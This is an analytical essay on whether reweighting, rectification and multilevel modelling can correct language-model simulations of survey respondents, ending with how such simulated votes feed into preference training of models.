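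Tigre and Souto suggest more generally that a poor match between the panel's demographics and the population's is an early warning that the answers may be wrong too. They base this on work by Jin and colleagues (2025), who examined 680 replication studies and found that the shift in how people with given traits responded was rarely larger than the shift in the traits themselves. However, this finding gives only an upper limit, so a panel with poor demographics could have large response errors but won't necessarily. The evidence also comes from replication studies, not from language models.

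Direct evidence that models simulate small groups worse is mixed. In Qi and colleagues' 2020 simulation, the racial group with the largest error was also the smallest: Native Americans, who made up 89 of the 5,141 voters. But Claude also underestimated the Democratic share by 10.6 points among men and 10.8 points among people with at most a high school education. For 2016, it had no statistically clear error for any racial group, but its figure for men was off by 9.4 points.

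A group's small size also limits the damage. Native American voters made up 1.7% of the sample, so their 13.5-point error moved the total by only about 0.2 points, while the error for men moved it by about 5. Doubling the weight of Native Americans would add about another 0.2 points. Amplification matters in a national total only when a group gains a substantial share of the weight, which usually means that the group is either large or heavily underrepresented in the panel.

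Li, Li and Qiu's results hint that small groups do fare worse, but they are hard to interpret. They compared GPT-4's answers on abortion with those of 395 subgroups defined by sex, race, education and religion. The highest possible score comes from always giving a subgroup's most common answer:

| | Highest possible match | GPT-4's match |
|---|---|---|
| Every subgroup counts equally | 77% | 55% |
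| Subgroups count by survey weight | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4 reached 71% of the maximum accuracy when all subgroups counted equally and 88% when larger subgroups counted more, which suggests it did worse on the small ones. However, that maximum is the accuracy of always guessing each subgroup's most common answer, and it is artificially high for the smallest subgroups. In a subgroup of one, for example, the guess is always right. The subgroups averaged only about 16 people, and some were much smaller.

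### Exaggeration that cancels out

Even if a model badly misjudges the groups that gain weight, its errors about other groups may offset those errors. For example, if a model portrays young people as too radical and old people as too conservative, the two errors push the pooled answer in opposite directions. This is the best reason to doubt the amplification argument, because the most common kind of exaggeration might not harm a correctly weighted total.

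In the simulations of the 2016 election, Claude made men 9.4 points too Republican and women 8.6 points too Democratic, but its estimate of the overall vote share was off by only 0.1 points. If a researcher had used a panel with 30% men and the model had made the same errors, the response error alone would have made the total 3.2 points too Democratic. Reweighting the panel to the real balance of men and women would have reduced that error to 0.1 points, even though the large errors for men and women would have remained.

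Suppose that a model exaggerates every group's distance from some fixed answer, the anchor, by the same factor. If a is the anchor and k is the factor, the simulated answer for a group whose true answer is m is

a + k(m − a).

When k is 1, the simulation is exact. When k is above 1, it exaggerates differences, and when k is between 0 and 1, it flattens them. If k is 0, every group gives the same answer, and if k is negative, the groups are in reverse order. Each group's response error is its simulated answer minus its true one, or (k − 1)(m − a). Averaging these errors with population weights gives

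error after weighting = (k − 1)(M − a),

where M is the true population average. If the anchor equals M, this is zero for any k. The model could make every group ten times as extreme as it really is, and the weighted total would still be exactly right.

Weighting is especially useful in this case. A model that exaggerates the differences between groups also exaggerates the effect of a wrong mix of groups, so the pooled error before weighting also includes the composition error multiplied by k. In the example, the composition error is −1.5 points. If the model exaggerates differences from the true average by a factor of 2.5, the unweighted total is 3.75 points too low, and weighting removes all of that error.

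Moving the anchor changes the outcome greatly. The table uses the same population, with true support of 52%, and the same factor of 2.5, so the gap between the simulated groups is always 25 points.

| Anchor | Simulated majority | Simulated minority | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's answer, 50% | 50% | 75% | 51.25% | 55% |
| The true average, 52% | 47% | 72% | 48.25% | 52% |
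| The minority's answer, 60% | 35% | 60% | 36.25% | 40% |

Weighting raises the total by 3.75 points in all three cases. This makes the result worse when the anchor is the majority's answer, corrects it when the anchor is the true average, and leaves a large error when the anchor is the minority's answer. To tell whether weighting will help, researchers therefore need to know the anchor as well as how much the model exaggerates the gap between groups.

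A model could plausibly anchor on the majority's answer, treating the majority as the ordinary case and portraying the minority by what makes it different, especially if outsiders wrote most of the text about the minority. It would then be accurate about the majority and exaggerate only the minority, as in the amplification argument.

Qi and colleagues didn't measure anchors, but we can roughly estimate them from their figures. They calculated the slope of the simulated vote shares against the real ones across groups, which is k. For men and women in 2020, Claude's slope was 3.58 and its total was 3.1 points too Republican, so by the formula the anchor was about 1.2 points more Democratic than the real average. In 2016 it was almost exactly at the average. The errors for men and women therefore offset each other well, but in 2020 Claude's large exaggeration multiplied a small misplacement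 of the anchor into a 3.1-point error.

In the same simulated votes for 2020, Claude exaggerated the differences between education groups by only 34%, but the anchor was roughly 9 points more Democratic than the average. The model made voters without a college degree too Republican by 0.4 to 10.9 points, depending on their education, and no comparable error in the other direction offset this. If a panel had too few of these voters, weighting it by education would increase their contribution to the response error. The total error might still fall, because the shortage itself would have made the panel too Democratic.

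Past elections may also be a favorable test because their results were widely reported. A model that has learned the national result could produce a total close to it while exaggerating the differences between groups. For a question that no one has polled before, there is no such result to learn.

The formula also assumes that one factor and one anchor describe all the groups. Even when every factor is 1, a model can be off by the same amount for every group, in which case there is no anchor. More importantly, a model may exaggerate some groups' positions more than others'. The stereotyping index in *When Synthetic Users Fail* measures how much more a trait explains in models' answers than in people's, so a high value doesn't mean that the same factor applies to every group. If a model moves some groups too far apart and puts others on the wrong side of the average, their errors may still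 cancel, but only by chance.

### More weight than a group's population share

When a model exaggerates how far groups differ from the population average, the errors cancel only if each group is weighted by its share of the population. They no longer cancel if a researcher deliberately gives small groups more weight than that, for example by counting every country or every type of organization equally.

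Suppose the researcher gives the majority and the minority equal weight. The correct pooled answer is now 55%, the average of the two groups' views, instead of 52%. A model that exaggerates differences from the population average by a factor of 2.5 puts the majority at 47% and the minority at 72%. The pooled answer is then 59.5%, which is 4.5 points too high, although the same simulated answers gave exactly the right result under population weights. The errors would cancel under equal weights if the model exaggerated differences from 55% instead.

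If the model instead exaggerates only the minority, giving 50% and 75%, the pooled answer is 62.5%, which is off by 7.5 points, compared with 3 points under population weights.

In both cases the researcher has to separate the intended change from the error. The move from 52% to 55% reflects a choice about whose views should count, while the move from 55% to 59.5% or 62.5% is the model's error. Comparing the pooled answer with a national poll would mix the two. The researcher should instead compare it with real answers from each group, weighted the same way as the simulated ones.

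Extra weight can also let errors about a very small group noticeably shift the overall estimate. If a group is 1% of the population and the model is 20 points wrong about it, the error shifts the estimate by 0.2 points under population weights. If the group gets 10% of the weight, the same error shifts it by 2 points. The second premise of the amplification argument is most likely to hold here, because small groups gain weight by design and researchers often have the fewest human answers for checking them.

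### Noise and the design effect

In human surveys, weighting also makes the estimate noisier, whether or not the answers are right. Survey statisticians measure the added noise with the design effect, a term coined by Leslie Kish. It is the variance of an estimate from the actual survey design divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people a simple random sample would need for the same precision.

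If weights are the only departure from a simple random sample, Kish's approximation in terms of the groups' shares is

design effect = Σ(W² / w).

The design effect from unequal weights equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, give the example of a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another. A survey interviews 1,000 people in each region to estimate both equally well. The design effect for the national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 interviews are as precise as about 1,471 from a simple random sample. The approximation assumes that the regions have similar averages and similar variation within them, and it can mislead if the variation differs much.

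In the example with the underrepresented minority, each minority answer gets a weight of 4 and each majority answer about 0.84. The design effect is 0.8² / 0.95 + 0.2² / 0.05, or about 1.47. A panel of 1,000 is then as precise as a simple random sample of about 680, and the standard error rises from about 1.6 points to 1.9.

Simulating more respondents makes up for this loss of precision but does not reduce the response error. If the model puts minority support at 75%, the weighted result with 1,000 respondents is 55%, give or take 3.8 points, a range that includes the true 52%. With 100,000 respondents, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points and the range no longer includes 52%. The response error is 3 points in both samples, but the smaller margin makes the wrong result look reliable.

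Language models' simulated answers often contain little random noise to remove. In Qi and colleagues' simulations, Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Zerhoudi split each model's squared error on questions with ordered answers into bias and random variation between draws. Random variation made up about 9% of the error for one model and about 1% or less for the other five. Even an unlimited number of simulated answers would therefore have left almost all of that error.

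The design effect is also a weaker warning sign than it is in a human survey, where a high value means that some group has too few respondents. A researcher with a language model can simulate more members of that group instead of weighting the existing ones. In the example, increasing the minority from 50 to 200 and cutting the majority to 800 lowers the design effect to 1, but the result is still 55%. Song and Hong's census-like Korean panel has a design effect of only about 1.002 after weighting. This means that the weights are nearly equal, but it doesn't measure whether a model would answer as those Koreans do.

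Tigre and Souto use the effective sample size to judge whether a simulated panel covers the target population well enough to reweight. They consider the coverage adequate if the effective size is more than 10% of the actual size, and advise abandoning the panel if it is below 1%. The panel with 5% minority members has an effective size of 68% of its actual size, far above the 10% threshold, yet weighting it quadruples the error when the simulated minority is at 75%. They therefore also require a comparison with real answers from each important subgroup before anyone relies on the panel.

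## What tests of weighting and correction have found

The best-known case of a weight distorting a result comes from a poll of real people. In 2016 the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* ran the Daybreak poll, which repeatedly questioned the same 3,000 or so Americans about the presidential election. It often showed Donald Trump ahead when other major polls had Hillary Clinton ahead. That October, Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* found that one panelist, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump, was shifting the national figures. In some editions of the poll, he had 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the least-weighted one, according to FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016), which repeats Cohn's numbers. He alone could add a point to Trump's margin, and he had raised Trump's support among black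 voters to double digits.

In a poll of 3,000 people, a respondent with 30 times the average weight makes up 30/3,000, or 1%, of the weighted sample. If black voters were 12% of that sample, the 19-year-old black man in Illinois who had this weight made up about 8% of them. The Week's *How a single 19-year-old man in Illinois wildly skewed a major poll* explains that his weight was so large partly because the poll weighted very small groups.

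An ordinary poll would probably have reached the 19-year-old Trump supporter only once. The next heavily weighted young black voter would most likely have supported Clinton, and the errors would have averaged out over time. The Daybreak poll kept surveying the same man, so the error stayed, Cohn wrote in a passage that Hot Air's *Yikes* (2016) reprints. Clinton took the lead when the man dropped out of the sample. The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) that weighting did not fully explain the poll's lean toward Trump.

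Simulating more young black men wouldn't fix a language model's mistake about them, because the model would repeat it, just as returning to the same panelist would repeat an error. The Illinois man's answer was true, and the error came from using it to represent other young black voters, so a fresh sample would have fixed it.

### Weighted panels checked against real answers

Song and Hong weighted the million invented Korean personas but did not survey them. Raking by sex, age and province reduced the total variation distance between the personas and the population register from 1.81 percentage points to 0.73. Some gaps remained, such as slightly too few women under 30 in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. Weighting each of the 204 cells directly removed these gaps. Neither method changed the personas' descriptions, so neither would change the answers a model gave based on them.

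Weighting can leave much more error than it removes. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, drew about 8,000 personas from the same collection. They had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model, answer as these personas, then weighted the answers to match the Korea Media Panel Survey by sex and age. On eight yes-or-no questions about digital services, the weighted answers were off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. In the survey, 62% of people watched short-form video, compared with 25% in Gemini's weighted answers and 48% in EXAONE's.

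Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, ran the most direct test. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics in 2026, then tried to reproduce the results with language models. Simulating the 996 people from their demographic traits produced roughly three times the error of asking a model once for the overall distribution of answers, with no information about the respondents, because the simulated people kept giving their group's stereotypical answer. Having each simulated person give a probability for every option, instead of a single answer, cut the error by 35–48%.

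Gordon and colleagues also adjusted the simulated and human responses in the same way, using multilevel regression with post-stratification, the method behind the Xbox estimate of the 2012 election. Kim reports that the remaining error did not change, which agrees with the error formula. But this is a weak test of whether weighting can do harm, because the simulated people were modeled on a sample that was already politically representative, so the weights probably had little to change.

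Weighting did more in a test where the panel and the target differed sharply. Tigre and Souto took an existing set of answers in which Falcon-40B, an open model, simulated participants in the 2016 American National Election Studies, and used this panel to estimate how young Democrats rate the Democratic Party on a scale from 0 to 100. The unweighted estimate was 33.1 points off, and weighting the panel to resemble young Democrats cut the error to 21.6. For older Republicans' rating of their own party, weighting cut the error from 28.8 points to 14.5. Such a large mismatch between panel and target is about as favorable a case for weighting as one could design, but at least half of the error remained in both estimates.

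In these tests, weighting either reduced the total error of a simulated panel or left it about the same, as in Jang and colleagues' study of Korean policy questions. Researchers have derived harm from weighting simulated respondents in theory but have not yet observed it. The closest observed cases are opt-in polls of real people, cited by Pew, in which demographic weighting sometimes increased the bias of the answers.

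It doesn't take an unusual model, however. Tigre and Souto also give the average rating of the Democratic Party by party for three models and for real people. Suppose that a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, so the true average rating is about 47.6. The ratings in this table are from their paper, while the panels are invented:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Error, panel 30% Democratic | Error, panel 70% Democratic | Error after weighting to 50% |
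|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 73.4 | 21.7 | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.3 | 19.0 | −7.2 | +21.4 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 33.0 | +0.8 | +21.3 | +11.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.1 | 24.7 | −13.7 | −1.6 | −7.7 |

GPT-4 rates the party about 11 points too high for both groups. In a panel with too few Democrats, the shortage lowers the average rating and offsets most of this error, so weighting raises the error from 0.8 points to 11.1. In a panel with too many Democrats, the same weighting roughly halves the error. Falcon's ratings are too low overall, so weighting reduces its error when the panel has too few Democrats and increases it when the panel has too many. Researchers can tell whether a model's ratings are too high or too low only by comparing them with human answers.

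### Rectification

Rectification means correcting a simulated estimate with a small sample of real answers. The researcher asks some people the question, has the model answer as those same people, and measures how far off it is on average. They then subtract that error from the result for the full simulated panel:

corrected estimate = λ × (average answer in the large simulated panel) + average over the human sample of (real answer − λ × simulated answer).

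The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulated answers count. Suppose 60% of a large simulated panel supports a policy. A researcher asks 100 randomly chosen people, and 50% support it, while the model predicts 58% support among those same people. With λ at 1, the model appears to be 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%. With λ at 0.5, both simulated figures are halved, and the estimate is 30 + (50 − 29) = 51%. With λ at 0, the estimate is the human result, 50%.

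If the people are a random sample of the population, the estimate is unbiased for any λ, because the model's average error enters the simulated panel and the correction with opposite signs and cancels. λ affects only how noisy the estimate is. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and a later version uses the λ that gives the least noise.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested it on three questions. One, from a US health survey, asked what people had eaten in the past day, from which the researchers calculated calories. The other two, from Pew, asked how people's standard of living compares with their parents' and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four models, the largest-known of them GPT-4o mini, produced the simulated answers, and 100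 human answers supplied the correction. The errors here are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions:

| How the researchers simulated the answers | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits only | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Personas written from people's earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |
| Model fine-tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |
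| Model fine-tuned on other Pew questions | 86.2% | 3.5% |

The improvement is large, but most of it came from the human answers. The best λ averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the simulated answers counted for little. When Krsteski and colleagues set λ to 1, the errors after correction were 7–19%, and the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

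A random sample of 100 people already gives an unbiased estimate without any model, so the fair measure of the model's contribution is the precision it adds. With the best λ, adding simulated answers to 100 human answers gave the same precision as 101 to 114 human answers alone, a gain in effective sample size of 1% to 14%.

The gain is small because it depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. If r is the correlation between real and simulated answers, then even with unlimited simulated answers the variance can fall only to 1 − r² of its original value. A correlation of 0.35 is equivalent to having about 14% more respondents, and doubling the effective sample would require a correlation of 0.71. Tigre and Souto cite a 2025 study in which Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", simulations of particular people, each built from more than 500 of the person's earlier answers.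 The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only 0.20, which would be equivalent to about 4% more respondents.

Researchers can also use human answers to train the model. With 1,000 answers to the food question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 to fine-tune the model and 800 for the correction.

### One correction for every group

Rectification guarantees the right average for the population but not for the groups within it. Krsteski and colleagues took their fine-tuned model's calorie estimates and shifted them all to agree with the corrected overall average. These are the errors for seven groups:

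| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.62% | 7.32% |
| Men | 13.86% | 8.72% |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 7.93% | 4.38% |
| Non-Hispanic black people | 5.79% | 3.45% |
| Mexican Americans | 7.77% | 4.83% |
| Household income of $35,000 to $44,999 | 8.34% | 4.25% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 8.34% | 5.54% |

The error shrank for six groups but grew by more than half for women. A single correction can do this because it moves every group's estimate by the same amount. Suppose a model's estimate is 300 calories too low for men and 100 too high for women, and the population is half men and half women. The overall average is 100 too low, so the researcher adds 100 to every estimate. That corrects the average, but the estimate is still 200 too low for men and is now 200 too high for women.

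In general, if a group's error is b and the average error is B, the correction leaves the group with an error of b − B. The group's error grows if it was in the opposite direction from the average, or in the same direction but less than half as large. The groups at risk are therefore the ones the model simulated best. Women had the smallest error of the seven before correction. Krsteski and colleagues report only the sizes of the errors, so it isn't clear which case applied to women.

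Corrected answers can also be less accurate than uncorrected ones if someone later changes the weights. In the calorie example, the corrected errors cancel only in a population that is half women. For a workforce that is 80% women, the uncorrected answers would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 calories too high on average, and the corrected answers would be 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 200 = 120 calories too high. The correction therefore has to be refitted whenever the weights change, including when a researcher gives small groups extra weight.

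The obvious remedy is to correct each group separately, which requires human answers from every group. If a group is 5% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include about five of its members. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the standard error for five people is about 22 percentage points, so the correction could easily be larger than the error it is meant to fix. Krsteski and colleagues warn that sparse or unrepresentative human data can pull estimates toward the majority's pattern and make them inaccurate for minorities.

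### Borrowing information from similar groups

A multilevel model is a compromise between one correction for everyone and a separate one for each group. It bases each group's estimate partly on its own members' answers and partly on the pattern across other groups, relying more on the pattern when the group has few answers. Survey researchers used such models long before they had simulated respondents, so a fair test should measure whether simulated answers improve on these models.

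Kim and Cho's corrected panel of simulated answers was less accurate than the real answers used to correct it. They used about 2,600 real answers to estimate how each model's error varied between groups, then checked the corrected answers against the rest of the survey. The correction reduced the average error for a group from 18.3 points to 4.9 for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE, but the 2,600 real answers alone gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected panel was more accurate only when the human sample was smaller than roughly 250 to 860 people, depending on the model and the method of comparison.

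Kim then compared ten methods on the same survey, after choosing the methods and the rule for judging them in advance. The methods estimated the use of digital services in 14 groups defined by sex and age, with between 50 and 800 human respondents. Of the methods that used only this small sample, the multilevel model did best at every sample size. Its average error was 8.8 points with 50 respondents and 3.0 with 800, compared with 13.0 and 4.7 for taking each group's own average. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as the simple averages would have been with about 384.

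Reusing the previous year's survey results for each group gave an error of 3.7 points, lower than the multilevel model's error when the new sample had 200 respondents or fewer. The old survey did better because it was larger, with 9,699 respondents. When Kim cut it down to the size of the new sample, the multilevel model was more accurate.

Simulated answers seem most useful for a group that no human survey has reached. To test this, Kim removed all the human answers from one group at a time and tried to estimate that group from the others:

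| Method | Error with 50 respondents | Error with 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE's answers as the starting estimate for each group | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Multilevel model without simulated answers | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Multilevel model with Gemini's answers as a covariate | 8.3 | 3.7 |

With the method in the top row, a researcher starts from a group's simulated answer and revises it as human answers from that group come in. If none come in, the estimate stays the same, however many people in other groups respond. When the simulated answer is a covariate instead, the multilevel model estimates from the observed groups how strongly real answers rise with simulated ones, then applies that relationship to the missing group.

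This can help even if the simulated answers are badly wrong, as Gemini's were, by 13.7 points on average. If a language model exaggerates every difference between groups by a similar factor, the multilevel model can learn to shrink those differences. It can also adjust for answers that are too high or too low overall, and learn to ignore a simulated pattern that is unrelated to the real one. It can't correct a language model that is right about most groups and wrong about the missing one.

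The result is promising, but Kim devised this combination after seeing how the planned methods performed. EXAONE's answers helped much less than Gemini's, giving a gain of 0.8 points with 50 respondents and no measurable gain with 200 or more. The test was also fairly easy, because the sample always included people of the same age and the other sex.

No method could correct the results for the "teens" group, whose simulated members were all 19. EXAONE's answers for the group differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 11.8 points from those of the survey's whole teens group, only 15.5% of whom were 19. Kim advises checking the personas' age limits before designing the study, then redrawing the groups or leaving out those that don't fit.

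### When the human sample is biased too

These corrections all rely on human answers, and people who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. Tigre and Souto propose a method for this case. The researcher needs a list of everyone invited to the survey, including those who didn't reply, and a simulated answer for each of them. They fit one model that predicts people's answers, using the simulated answer as one of its inputs, and another that predicts who replies. The estimate is then the average, over everyone invited, of

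predicted answer + (real answer − predicted answer) / (probability of replying),

where people who didn't reply contribute only the predicted answer. If someone had a one-in-four chance of replying, the gap between their real and predicted answers counts four times, on behalf of three similar people who stayed silent.

If either of the two models is right, the estimate will be close to the truth in a large sample. However, everyone on the list must have had some chance of replying, and among people with the same recorded traits and simulated answer, willingness to reply must be unrelated to the real answer. A company that buys a ready-made panel of 200 people, with no record of who declined, can't use the method.

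Tigre and Souto tested correction by hiding real answers in complete datasets. When the chance of an answer being hidden depended only on recorded information, the estimated party ratings were off by less than 0.03 points on the 100-point scale. When it depended on the rating itself, they were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. More simulated answers wouldn't help in that case, because the data don't show how people whose answers are missing differ from those who answered.

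They also withdrew an earlier version of their method that had cut the error for young Democrats from 33.1 points to 0.2. When they checked the algebra, they found that the term meant to correct the model's mistakes canceled itself out, leaving mostly the average of the human answers. This mistake is easy to miss because any method that includes a good human sample will look accurate. A test of a correction should therefore always report how accurate the same human answers are on their own.

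### Questions that no one has put to people

Rectification requires human answers to the question being studied. When there are none, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) uses the model's record on earlier questions instead. Suppose a simulated panel puts support for a policy at 40%, with a margin of 1 point for random variation. If the model was within 12 points of the truth on 90% of similar past questions, adding the two margins gives a more realistic range of 40% plus or minus 13 points. The full method can also shift the range if the model usually errs in one direction.

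One test used ratings of parties and social groups by different kinds of American voters, with 33 comparisons from an earlier survey used to set ranges wider than the usual confidence intervals. The usual intervals, which treat simulated answers as real ones, were far too narrow and missed the true ratings. The wider ranges were meant to contain the true ratings 85% of the time, and did so about that often.

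The guarantee depends on the new question being like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones, and a novel question may be harder for the model than any of those. The guarantee is also an average across all questions and groups, so the ranges could be right 85% of the time overall but regularly wrong for one small group. A researcher who plans to give that group more weight should check the model's past errors for it separately.

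### Agents built from interviews

Researchers can try to make each simulated person more accurate instead of correcting the pooled answers. In the best-known attempt, Park and colleagues used long interviews to narrow the accuracy gaps between groups. An interview can reveal that a particular Republican favors gun control, so the model can rely less on what Republicans usually think.

Later results are mixed. In Gordon and colleagues' study, adding interview transcripts to the demographic traits halved the loss of variation among simulated people, but the simulation was still less accurate than asking the model once for the overall distribution. Krsteski and colleagues had a model write personas from people's earlier answers, but before correction these were hardly better than demographic traits alone. These results concern whole samples, though, and a method could narrow the gaps in accuracy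 between groups without making the total much more accurate.

Tigre and Souto examined digital twins of 2,058 Americans, which GPT-4.1-mini had simulated from each person's answers to hundreds of questions. Asked whether they would buy various groceries at given prices, the twins said yes 43.1% of the time and the real people 44.1%. Tigre and Souto also calculated how much real answers rose when simulated ones did, where 1 is ideal. The figures were between 0.80 and 0.93 for every age, race and income group, which is much more even than most results for demographic personas. But they were between 0.21 and 0.28 in a separate analysis aimed only at high-income shoppers, so the evenness may not hold when the target population changes. The same twins were poor at reproducing common reasoning errors, with a correlation of about 0.39 on one well-known test, compared with 0.86 for the groceries.

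Building agents from interviews also brings back the shortage of respondents that simulation was supposed to solve. Someone has to interview members of every group, and the groups that pollsters struggle to reach will again supply only a few. An agent built from an interview with the Illinois man would have correctly reproduced his support for Trump, but with 30 times the average weight, it would have distorted the poll just as he did.

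## From weighted answers to a value target

A simulated panel that misjudges a group puts a wrong number in a pollster's report, but if a developer trains a model to match the panel's answers, the mistake becomes one of the model's preferences and can affect what it later recommends or chooses. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model in this way on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly.

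### The simulated citizen assembly

A real citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to discuss a contentious issue and agree on a recommendation. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a model to prefer what such an assembly would prefer. They used short descriptions of events, such as the United States adopting a national carbon tax or "you" receiving a kayak. Each question offers two events and asks which one the respondent would prefer. They built 12,746 questions from 373 events and produced a target for each question in four steps:

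1. They sampled six people from the 2023 American Community Survey, taking each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state.
2. They made each person a Democrat or a Republican, with equal probability.
3. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to vote as each of the six.
4. They recorded the share of votes for each event. If four of the six chose the first event, its target was 4/6, or about 67%.

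They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,196 of the questions. If p is the vote share of the first event and P is the model's probability of choosing it, the training minimizes

loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P).

The loss is smallest when P equals p, so a vote of four to two pulls the model toward 67% rather than certainty. Researchers call such fractional targets soft labels. A second term in the loss kept the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their previous values, to preserve its other abilities.

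On the 2,550 questions left out of training, the original model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 90.6%. These figures measure agreement with simulated citizens, and no real person voted on any of the questions, so a model that copied all of Llama-3.3-70B's mistakes about Americans would score 100%.

The test questions were also fairly similar to the training questions. Each event appears in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions were mostly new pairings of familiar events. The simulated citizens also voted without discussion, which makes the procedure more like a poll than an assembly.

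### How errors about groups enter the target

The census survey doesn't ask about party, so the researchers assigned it without considering race, occupation or state. The assembly had no independents, and ignoring race made about half of its Black citizens Republicans. In Shor and colleagues' American sample, only about 7% of Black partisans were Republicans (121 of 1,803). The assembly gave Black Republicans roughly seven times their real weight among Black partisans, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had misjudged this group's majority position on half the issues in the same study. Llama-3.3-70B may do better, but this is the kind of case the amplification argument is about.

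Even a model that answered perfectly for every combination of race and party would misstate Black opinion in this assembly. Suppose 80% of Black Democrats and 30% of Black Republicans prefer some event. Real support among Black partisans would be about 77%, but the assembly would show 55%. Part of this error cancels nationally because the assembly makes other groups too Democratic.

Models also have trouble with people whose traits seldom go together. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. They gave seven models a demographic trait and an opinion, and had them write statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite.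 The table shows how often the statements supported the assigned opinion, averaged over the models:

| Subject of the opinion | Typical combination | Incongruous combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The prompt stated the opinion outright, yet the models sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical opinion instead. Voting in the assembly is harder, because the prompt doesn't state what a Black Republican nurse in Ohio thinks of a carbon tax. Mixed views are also common. Liu and colleagues found that 44.5% of self-described liberal or conservative Americans hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. But they tested models from the time of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 did as well on incongruous combinations involving gender as on typical ones. The penalty for Llama-3.3-70B could be smaller.

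The assembly's prompt may have pushed the votes further toward stereotypes. It told the model to take account of biases that fit the profile, and to use a matching accent, tone and diction. Speaking style can't appear in a vote for A or B, so the instruction about it could affect the vote only by making the model act out the stereotype more strongly.

The prompt also included instructions for Democrats not to assume far-left views and for Republicans not to assume moderate ones. The first instruction moves simulated Democrats toward the center and the second moves simulated Republicans away from it, so both move the target to the right. This might correct a model that makes everyone too left-wing, or it might overcorrect.

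Six seats are also too few to include every group on every question. A group with 12% of the population has no member among six randomly chosen people on about 46% of questions (0.88⁶). These absences matter less because the model learns from all the questions together. With about 55 training questions per event and six votes on each, the group still casts about 39 votes on questions involving any given event. A group with 1% of the population casts about three, which is too few for the model to learn much from. More seats would solve this problem but wouldn't correct the model's mistakes about the group.

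### A reversed preference

Weighting can change which of two events a model learns to prefer. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population, and 55% of the minority and 46% of the majority prefer event A to event B. True support for A is then 47.8%, so the public narrowly prefers B. Suppose also that a language model simulates the majority correctly but puts the minority's support for A at 75%.

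| | Minority's share | Support for A | Preferred event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 20% | 47.8% | B |
| Simulated panel before weighting | 5% | 47.5% | B |
| Simulated panel after weighting | 20% | 51.8% | A |

As in the earlier example, weighting removes one of two errors that nearly cancelled, leaving a panel with the right proportions but the wrong preference. The weighted panel's preference reverses whenever the model estimates minority support above 66%. The unweighted panel's preference can't reverse, because even unanimous minority support would raise its total only to 48.7%.

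The effect on the trained model depends on the labels. With soft labels, its target probability of choosing A rises from about 48% to 52%, which is close to even in both cases. If the developer trains on the majority's choice, the target rises from 0 to 100%. Soft labels offer less protection if the finished model always gives its most likely answer, because that answer also changes from B to A.

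A single six-person vote couldn't distinguish 47.8% from 51.8%, but a consistent error of that size would change many results over thousands of questions. If true support were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the assembly's 10,196 training questions, overstating it by 4 points every time would reverse the result on about 400 of them. These would all be closely divided questions, on which a developer has the most reason to consult the public.

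### Training for the worst-served group

Some researchers want small groups to count for more than their population share when a developer trains a model on people's preferences. Developers usually do this training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If everyone's comparisons go into one reward model, its predictions mostly reflect the preferences of the larger groups.

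In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this with two groups that preferred different kinds of response. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the reward model did worse than guessing for the minority.

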